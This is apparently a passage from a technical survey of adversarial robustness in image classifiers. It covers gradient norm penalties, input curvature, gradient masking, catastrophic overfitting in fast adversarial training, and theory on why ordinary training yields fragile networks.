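| Network | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
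|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.82 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.42 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.73 |

The robust models' gradients are about 50 to 100 times shorter. Within the robust Swin-B, the mean length was 10.96 for images that it still classified correctly after a ten-step PGD attack and 75.90 for the rest. This comparison within the model is less informative than it seems, because the second group includes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The network gives the correct class a low probability on those images, which by itself lengthens the loss gradient.

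An attack can still succeed on an image with a short gradient. On the standard ResNet-50, the PGD attack failed on 0.25% of the images, and their mean gradient norm was only 0.03. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so it succeeded on these images too.

These measurements only show that short gradients accompany robustness. For the intervention, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a Swin-B already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on natural images with the objective

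0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓ loss‖₁

where ε is 4/255. The network receives pixel values that have been divided by their standard deviation σ = 0.225, so dividing ε by σ expresses the attack limit in the network's own units. Since the penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the loss, the objective corresponds to first order to training against an attack of 6/255. The comparison network started from pretrained weights too and received adversarial training with three PGD steps at 4/255. All the robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack.

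| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on attacked images. The two methods were nearly equal at a perturbation limit of 1/255, although adversarial training might have done better if it had targeted that smaller limit. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

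The checks all gave evidence against gradient masking, an obvious concern when training shortens the gradient that many attacks follow. Doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack increased their success by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks increased it by 0.08. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy under a PGD attack transferred from the adversarially trained network, but only 54% when the same attack was computed on the penalised network itself. If its own gradients were uninformative, the transferred attack should have been stronger. The difference also shows how much transfer tests like those of 2017 can overstate robustness.

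Single-step adversarial training did worse than the gradient penalty, although the two are equivalent to first order. At epoch 57, a Swin-B trained with single-step attacks had 52% accuracy under the single-step attack and 9.78% under a 100-step PGD attack. A network can lower its loss at the one point where a single-step attack lands while the loss stays high at other points within the perturbation limit. This shortcut does not work with the penalty, which measures the slope at the image itself, and the penalised network showed no such collapse in accuracy.

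On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, a small residual network trained with the penalty reached 39.60% robust accuracy and 77.74% clean accuracy. With adversarial training, it reached 42.05% robust accuracy and 69.81% clean accuracy. Both robust figures are low for 2024, so the adversarial training baseline is weak.

### Why the activation function matters

The objective was almost the same as in earlier work, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that it succeeded this time because of the activation function. Modern transformers use smooth functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Earlier convolutional networks mostly used ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.

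They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with one of two similar smooth functions, GELU or SiLU. This destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it for three epochs. They also trained the ReLU version for three more epochs to keep the comparison fair. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the penalty or adversarial training.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
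|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient norm penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient norm penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points under the penalty but only one under adversarial training.

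The reason is that step 4 of double backpropagation differentiates the slopes of the activation functions. The slope of a ReLU is constant on either side of zero, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Consider a unit with a weight of 5 whose activation function receives the value 0.1. With ReLU, the unit's output has a slope of 5 with respect to its input. Lowering the unit's bias (the constant it adds) by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to zero. But the derivative of the slope with respect to the bias is zero, so gradient descent on the slope doesn't change the bias. With GELU, that derivative is 3.95, which predicts that lowering the bias by 0.2 would reduce the slope by 0.79. The actual reduction is 0.80, from 2.90 to 2.10.

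In a ReLU network, gradient descent on the penalty therefore does not account for how switching units on or off would change the input gradient. Units still switch as the weights change, and the penalty then jumps in ways that the computed derivatives do not capture. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make the more general point that the penalty's own gradient does not exist everywhere, so following it is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it only needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and the loss is continuous even where a unit switches.

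The experiment used one penalty strength for all three activation functions. ReLU networks failed at this strength while the other two kinds did not, but a weaker penalty might have harmed them less and brought some benefit. Finlay and Oberman's finite difference, which they did use on ReLU networks, may have less trouble with ReLU, because its two points can lie in different linear regions, and the difference between their losses then reflects the units that switched in between. The optimiser may also have contributed to the earlier failures. In the experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, even smooth networks collapsed unless they were trained with an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately, and a very small initial learning rate.

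### Cause and the remaining gap

Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 0% to 51.58% when the training objective added nothing but a penalty on gradient length. This is good evidence for the middle of the three strengths of claim, that imposing short gradients on a network makes it robust, at least for image networks with smooth activation functions. It does not isolate length as the immediate cause. The penalty also made the gradients smoother and more like the image, and any of these changes could be doing part of the work. (A separate experiment in the same paper constrains the gradient's direction and leaves its length free.)

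Gradient length at natural images does not fully determine robust accuracy. The mean L2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B, against 28.7 for the standard one, yet the two robust networks differ by 4.5 points in robust accuracy. This is probably because the penalty controls the gradient only at the image, and a short distance away the penalised network's gradient grows faster. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole gap, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list the gap among their open questions. They also applied the penalty at attacked images, which gave 56.49% robust accuracy, but that run started from the adversarially trained network, already at 56.12%, so it provides little evidence about whether the penalty alone could close the gap.

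### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training still holds the records. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leading RobustBench entries as of July 2026:

- on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy;
- on ImageNet at 4/255, 62.12% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set both robustness records on the leaderboard, which previously stood at 73.71% and 59.56%. It added operators to adversarially trained networks to suppress variation of the internal features around their means. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Robustness still comes with lower accuracy, as the best standard models reach 99.5% and 91.0% clean accuracy.

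Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report a higher ImageNet figure than these entries, 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They adversarially trained a network with about a billion parameters on more than a billion images. To limit computation, they started with small images and single-step attacks, and used full-size images and three-step attacks only in a short final stage. The penalised Swin-B, at 51.58%, is far below these figures, though above the mean of 46.69% that Bunzel gives for the 30 robust ImageNet models. Much of the difference may come from scale, since no comparable result is reported here for a gradient penalty on a network of that size.

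Recent work has looked for penalties that control a network's sensitivity with less computation. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises each layer separately. The penalty for each hidden unit is the squared slope of its activation function times the squared length of its weight vector, which requires no backward pass to the input. In 960 runs with small fully connected networks on images, text, tables and heart signals, this method averaged 76.70% accuracy, against 76.36% for an ordinary squared gradient penalty and 76.27% for no regularisation. Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks, so the results cover accuracy on clean and noisy data but not adversarial robustness.

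Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do test robustness. For any given input, a ReLU layer acts as multiplication by the identity matrix minus a rank-one matrix that can be written down from the forward-pass values. These rank-one terms yield a few directions in which the network is especially sensitive, and training penalises the network's response along them without differentiating with respect to the input. An epoch takes as long as one of adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. By their timings, that is about 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, slightly less than the 2.5 times that double backpropagation took on Swin-B.

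Their experiments cover only MNIST. The method matches three-step adversarial training for L2 changes of up to 2% of the image's length, but changes that small do little harm even to the undefended network, which is 98.63% accurate against 98.97% for theirs. At 15%, their network's accuracy is 60.33%, compared with 72.53% for three-step and 76.03% for 40-step adversarial training. Under L-infinity attacks, it is less accurate than adversarially trained networks at every size tested. At 0.15 per pixel, its accuracy is 12.57%, compared with 47.76% for 40-step adversarial training, although all of these networks were trained for L2 attacks.

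## How gradients change around an input

A gradient norm penalty shrinks the loss gradient at the image, but an attack ends some distance away, where the gradient may be quite different. *Input curvature* describes how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. For the loss, this curvature is given by the Hessian H, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to input values i and j. A small change δ to the image changes the loss gradient by about Hδ. The curvature along a direction v of length 1 is v·Hv, and the largest eigenvalue of H is the greatest curvature in any direction.

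The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, so researchers usually estimate its effect along a few directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use the difference between two gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇loss(x + hv) − ∇loss(x)) / h

The step h is kept well above zero so that the estimate reflects how the gradient changes over a distance comparable to the size of the attack, rather than within a single linear region, where the gradient is constant.

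*Local linearity* can also be measured without second derivatives. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the largest gap between the loss and its first-order approximation within the attack limit:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x) |

If the loss is linear within the limit, γ is zero.

### How curvature shortens the distance

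The second-order expansion of the loss around an image, with g for the loss gradient, is

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

With two classes, the label flips when the loss reaches log 2, or about 0.693. Let c be the amount by which the loss at the image falls short of this. To first order, the L2 distance to the decision boundary is c/‖g‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues solve the quadratic version. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of H and is positive, the distance is at least

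(‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

Replacing ‖g‖ with the size of the gradient's component along the direction of greatest curvature gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along that direction.

They coincide in the two-pixel model, where c is 0.322, the loss gradient has length 1.55 and ν is 5.35. The true distance is 0.16. The first-order estimate from the loss is 0.21, and the quadratic formula gives 0.162.

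With c and the gradient fixed, raising ν to 50 cuts the distance to 0.087, and raising ν to 500 cuts it to 0.033. At ν = 500 the gradient has little effect on the distance, and removing it would increase the distance only to √(2c/ν) = 0.036.

In trained networks, the gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the loss gradient and the direction of greatest curvature in a standard network, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. After adversarial fine-tuning, the average cosine was 0.90.

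These bounds assume that the loss is quadratic. The lower bound becomes a guarantee if ν limits the curvature everywhere between the image and the attacked image. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such limits from bounds on the individual layers and uses them for certificates and as a training penalty.

### Flat at every data point, fragile beside it

Consider a classifier with one input x between 0 and 1 and two training points, x = 0 in class A and x = 1 in class B. It computes a score s(x), uses s as the logit of A and −s as the logit of B, and so predicts A when s is positive. Here are three possible scores:

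| Score s(x) | Value at 0 and 1 | Slope at both points | Size of second derivative at both | Largest gap to the linear approximation within 8/255 | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(πx) | 1, −1 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| cos(101πx) | 1, −1 | 0 | 100,680 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 2cos(101πx), cut off at ±1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |

At every data point, all three classifiers have the same logits and the same loss, and the gradient of every output is zero. The first-order distance formula therefore divides a margin of 2 by zero and gives each classifier an infinite distance. Yet a change of just over 0.005 to the input changes the predictions of the second and third. Replacing 101 with a large enough odd number brings the boundary arbitrarily close to the data, so measuring logits and gradients only at the data points cannot guarantee any robustness.

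The second derivative identifies the cosine with 101 half-waves but not the flat-topped version, which is exactly constant within 0.0033 of each data point, so every derivative there is zero. Distinguishing this version from the first classifier requires a measurement that covers a whole neighbourhood, such as γ or a Lipschitz constant.

Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, gives a similar construction for the internal features of a network. The data are four points in a square, two per class, and a ReLU network's decision boundary is 1/4 away from each. Adding narrow triangular spikes just to the right of the points leaves all features and logits at the data unchanged, but moving any point by a spike's half-width η flips its predicted label. The robust radius shrinks with η, while clean accuracy stays perfect.

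The two constructions hold different things fixed. Alqithami's spikes begin at the data points, so the network has a kink there and the slope on one side grows as the spike narrows. An attacker who computed that slope would notice the spike. Starting each spike slightly further to the right would leave the gradients at the data unchanged as well. Both examples show that clean measurements are not enough to determine robustness, but neither shows that training produces such functions, a limitation Alqithami acknowledges for his own example.

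### Gradient masking

A PGD attack on the cosine classifier never moves if it starts exactly at x = 0, because the gradient there is zero. This is a simple example of gradient masking, which can make a fragile network look robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, all of which claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the masking took three forms:

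- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence first passes the image through an operation with no useful derivative. If the operation changes the image only a little, an attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary at random because the defence randomises the network or the image. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
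- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences, reducing their accuracies to between 0% and 9%, not counting the adversarial training that some of them added. They partially defeated the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47%.

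Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masking:

- single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the gradient succeed more often than attacks with it;
- attacks of unlimited size do not always succeed;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss;
- a larger limit does not make attacks more successful.

Each sign means that an attack expected to be stronger did worse than a weaker one, or that an attack failed when it should have been certain to succeed. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a model does not mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

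Evaluations now usually run attacks with more steps and many random starts, add transfer and gradient-free attacks, and adapt the attack to the defence. Some also inspect the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, reports the lengths of the loss gradients and compares the slope they predict in random directions with the measured change in the loss over small steps. This comparison detects incorrect gradients, but it would not detect a correct gradient that is uninformative about what happens further away. On the flat tops of the third cosine classifier, for instance, the predicted and measured slopes are both zero.

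Masking can also arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ordinary networks trained on images from voting ballots became so confident that rounding turned their loss gradients to zero. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, finds no standard procedure for ruling out masking that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together.

### Training for low curvature

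If a highly curved loss both brings the boundary closer and makes attacks less reliable, it makes sense to train networks for low curvature. To see how adversarial training affects curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first fine-tuned a standard CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. The eigenvalues of the Hessian shrank sharply. The gap in accuracy between weak and strong attacks also nearly closed, because one step is almost as effective as twenty when the loss is nearly linear. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under a single-step attack and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%.

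The drop in curvature could have been a by-product, so they imposed it directly. Their method, CURE, trains on natural images and adds the penalty

‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

where z is the sign of the loss gradient, scaled to length 1. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, against 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4%, against 45.8%. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the 41.4% only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack did worse than PGD, so masking probably does not explain the result.

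This is good evidence that the penalty causes robustness, but less clear evidence that low curvature does. The difference between two gradients shrinks if both get shorter, so CURE also penalises gradient length.

Qin and colleagues treat the two quantities separately. By the definition of γ, no attack within the limit can change the loss by more than

|δ·∇loss(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Their local linearity regulariser, LLR, searches for the change δ at which the linear approximation is worst, then adds both terms at that δ to the training loss with separate weights. The search takes only a few gradient steps. The network uses a smooth activation function because the method needs a smooth loss.

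On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images at 4/255, LLR with two search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours for LLR and 36 hours for adversarial training on the same hardware. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LLR reached 52.81% under the strongest attack and adversarial training reached 49.79%. Qin and colleagues also retested the published CURE network and measured 37.57%. These figures predate AutoAttack, and later adversarially trained networks have far surpassed them.

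In one experiment, they dropped the gradient term and penalised only the linearity term, γ, with a two-step search, and still got 44.50% on CIFAR-10. The cross-entropy loss curves whenever the logits change, unless the network is already almost certain, so keeping γ small also limits the slope. The curvature penalty therefore partly penalises the gradient's length, as it does in CURE. Qin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind on the slope under a quadratic approximation.

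### Catastrophic overfitting

In the same study, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps ended with 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a γ of around 10, while training with four steps reached 45.91% with a γ of around 0.1. The collapse to 0% is called *catastrophic overfitting*. A network trained on single-step attacks is moderately robust for many epochs, then suddenly loses all robustness to stronger attacks.

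Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. To track the curvature, they measured *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the attack limit:

E[ cos( ∇loss(x), ∇loss(x + η) ) ], with each entry of η uniform between −ε and ε

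Its value is 1 if the loss is linear within the limit and near 0 if the gradients at nearby points are unrelated.

| Around epoch 23 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under the single-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The single-step attack is optimal only if the gradient stays constant up to the perturbation limit. If it doesn't, the network can learn to lower the loss only at the points the attack produces, as the Swin-B trained on single-step attacks did, and nothing in the training corrects this.

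Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the cause in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, which collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. On a clean image its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLUs after it were off, but faint random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks.

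Earlier researchers had delayed the collapse by starting the attack at a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps because it makes the training attacks shorter, so that the linear approximation holds better, and not because it makes them more varied, as the earlier researchers believed. Without a random start, reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% achieved with a random start.

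To prevent the collapse, GradAlign adds a penalty on one minus the gradient alignment to single-step adversarial training. It worked on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation limit tested, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation. Gradient alignment is a cosine and ignores the length of the gradients, so GradAlign is a cleaner test of the role of curvature than CURE. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the gap to the linear approximation for the same purpose.

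Later work supports the link between curvature and the collapse, but leaves open what starts it. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, recorded the batches just before one. Gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3775, while the accuracies under single-step and multi-step attacks separated only around batch 3825. They also compare the gradient at the start of a training attack with the gradient at its end, which costs nothing extra because training computes both anyway. For a small step of size α along v, they show that

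1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. Misalignment is therefore a direct measure of curvature relative to gradient length.

Teymourian and colleagues add that a collapsed network overfits to the size of the training attack. One network trained on attacks of size 8/255 had high accuracy under single-step attacks of 6/255 but not of 2/255. Their method adapts the step size to the measured curvature and also draws a random step for each pixel value. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with less than 2% for two earlier remedies. They credit both the variety and the size of the attacks, but size mattered more in their ablation. Removing the random draws lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%.

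Other remedies work without aligning gradients. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning logits instead did better than GradAlign in half the training time, and that adding noise to the images was enough on its own. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few input values, and avoids the collapse by adapting the norm of the attack.

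Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, instead attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss. Pan kept a running average of the weights during training and moved in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under ten-step PGD. Minimising the training loss would therefore do little to reverse the drift. Pan prevented every collapse by combining a suitable training loss with resetting the weights to their average whenever validation robustness dropped. Resetting failed with plain single-step training.

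Pan's account complements the curvature account more than it competes with it. It explains why training does not recover. Pan, too, saw the directions of the single-step and multi-step attacks diverge over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. It seems well established that curvature makes the single-step attack fail, but it is less clear why training moves towards high curvature. The collapse results in unintended gradient masking. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%.

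### Unstable gradient maps

Curvature also matters to people who use the gradient as an explanation. A small change δ to the image turns the gradient g shown in a saliency map into about g + Hδ. By the formula of Teymourian and colleagues, this rotates the map by an angle of roughly ‖(Hδ)⊥‖/‖g‖. The map is therefore unstable when the curvature is large relative to the length of the gradient. This can happen far from any decision boundary, so a network may keep the same label under every small change while the explanation changes completely.

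Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour tested this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), using maps of the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability. For each image, they searched for a small change that rotates the map as far as possible while barely affecting the network's output. Sensitivity is the distance between the original and changed maps after each is scaled to length 1, so 0 means no rotation and 2 means a complete reversal. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

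| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Squared gradient norm penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Smooth activation, from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation, swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a rotation of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6, although the values varied widely around these averages. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the penalty in the third row explicit curvature regularisation, but it acts on the length of the loss gradient and affects curvature only indirectly. The network in the last row guesses at random, so stability alone is not enough to judge a map by.

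Mehrpanah and colleagues' own proposal is a higher learning rate, which adds no computation. Large learning rates favour weights around which the training loss is flat. Under several assumptions, including that training is close to convergence, they prove that this also lowers the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. In a vision transformer whose gradient maps were already fairly stable, the sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07. However, a higher learning rate can make maps built from the transformer's attention weights less stable, because it concentrates the attention, and the stability of these maps depends on that concentration.

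## Why ordinary training leaves gradients pointing away from the data

A classifier with two weights shows how ordinary training can produce a fragile model. The data are two points, (1, 0) in class A and (−1, 0) in class B. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B, and predicts A when the score is positive. Its weights start at (1, c).

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of the training point. Both points lie on the first axis, so updates change only w₁, and w₂ stays at c.

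With c = 10, the classifier labels both points correctly from the start. But the gradient of its score is (1, 10), with a length of 10.05, so the decision boundary passes about 0.1 from each point. With c = 0, it would be 1 away. Training moves the boundary away from the points as w₁ grows, but very slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ takes about 220,000 steps to reach 10, and the boundary is then only 0.71 away.

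Several common additions to training act on c:

- *Weight decay* adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training objective, which multiplies c by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, c falls from 10 to 0.1 in about 4,600 steps, and the boundary ends up almost exactly 1 away.
- Random noise gives the training points a second coordinate. A nonzero c then lets the noise disturb the score, which raises the average loss, so the average loss is lowest at c = 0.
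- A penalty on the squared length of the score's gradient is the same as weight decay here, because that gradient is the weight vector.

Penalising the loss gradient is more common but less reliable, because training can shorten that gradient by raising the probability of the correct class instead of lowering c. At the weights (1, 10), a small step that reduces the loss gradient's squared length raises w₁ about seven times as much as it lowers c.

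### Frozen weights in a network

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this argument to networks with one hidden layer. The network computes

N(x) = Σ u_i · ReLU(w_i · x)

with m hidden units and d inputs. The data lie in a flat subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ directions unused. The entries of each w_i start as random numbers with variance 1/d. Each u_i is fixed at plus or minus 1/√m, and training changes only the w_i. The theorem makes no assumption about the number of training points or their arrangement within the subspace.

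Every update to w_i is again a sum of multiples of training points, so the part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The input gradient of N is the sum of u_i·w_i over the units that are on. If k units are on at a point in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient is a sum of k random vectors that training has never touched. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), its length is at least

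√( kℓ / (2md) )

If half the units are on and half the directions are unused, the bound is 0.35. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in the subspace they span, 93% of the 3,072 dimensions would be unused and the bound would be 0.48. A smaller data subspace therefore means a longer perpendicular gradient, though the effect levels off once most directions are unused. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already identified the number of unused directions as a key source of adversarial examples, and found that some classification algorithms are less sensitive to it than others.

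A gradient of length 0.5 is large enough that the change needed to flip the label becomes small relative to the input as d grows. If each value has a size of about 1, the input has length √d, while the score at the points nearest the boundary grows only like a power of log d, because training almost stops once the loss is tiny. This result applies to very large d and gives no numerical guarantee for small images.

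A long gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, since the score may level off before the label changes. A second theorem constructs a single direction perpendicular to the data. Moving any point in the subspace along this direction, by a distance proportional to the point's score, flips its label. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units for images of CIFAR-10's size. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

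Weight decay multiplies the perpendicular gradient by 1 − ηλ at each step, as it does c, and smaller initial weights make that gradient shorter from the start. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a larger number increased the distance to the decision boundary under unrestricted PGD attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data, but barely changed it under attacks confined to the 32 dimensions. Because only the initial weights changed, this is good causal evidence that leftover weights made these networks fragile.

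Photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, though. The last 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over 2,856 directions, so training can still change the weights along them somewhat. On a curved manifold, the unused directions also differ from image to image, so a direction perpendicular to the data at one image may lie along it at another. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case open.

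### Fragile solutions without unused directions

Gradient descent can also produce fragile networks when the data vary in every direction. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for data in k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d, and random noise spreads the points around each centre in all d directions.

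*Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Earlier theorems describe this bias for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives the direction of the weights towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a score of at least 1 in favour of its class. Frei and colleagues show that a network at any such stationary point classifies nearly all new points correctly if the training set has at least k·(ln d)² points. They also show that, if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, adding a single change of length about √(d/k) to the inputs, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, flips the label such a network gives to nearly every new point.

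Two classifiers with explicit formulas help explain this. The first is linear. Its weight vector is the sum of class A's cluster centres minus the sum of class B's, divided by d. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, the score at each has size 1 and the gradient has length √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) away. The second classifier has one hidden unit per cluster, with a bias that keeps the unit off at all the other clusters. Its score at a centre has size 2 and its gradient has length 4/√d, so the boundary is √d/2 away. With 10,000 inputs and 25 clusters, these distances are 20 and 50. Both classifiers label the data correctly, but the first is sensitive to all 25 cluster directions at once, while the second is sensitive only to the direction of the nearby cluster. The trained networks are not linear, but like the first classifier they are sensitive to all the cluster directions at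 once.

Unlike the weight c, every cluster direction here carries information about the class. The attack adds a little of each centre in the opposing class and subtracts a little of each centre in the point's own class. Smaller initial weights do not help, because the theorem holds for any starting point from which training reaches a low loss. Weight decay probably will not help either, because the fragile solutions already come from a problem that minimises the length of the weights.

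Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace the problem to the ReLU. When the initial weights are small, each hidden unit's weight vector first turns towards a weighted sum of the centres that activate the unit. With ReLU, all these centres count equally, so the vector turns towards the average of a class. They raise the ReLU's output to a power p and divide by ‖w‖^(p−1), which makes each centre count in proportion to cos^(p−1) of its angle to the weight vector.

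Suppose a unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two centres of the same class. If p = 1, the centres pull equally, and the unit turns towards their average. If p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, which is more uneven than the ratio of the cosines, 0.8 to 0.6, so the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

For centres of length 1, they proved that a classifier built from class averages fails under changes of about 1/√k, while one with a unit for each centre withstands changes of up to about 0.71. They conjectured that training reaches these classifiers, and supported this with a partial analysis and experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. In networks they trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, a larger p improved robustness, but the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

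In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) then proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting, for ordinary gradient descent with a finite number of steps. Their proof requires the input dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, or roughly ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. In simulations, however, networks also learned class averages from data with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

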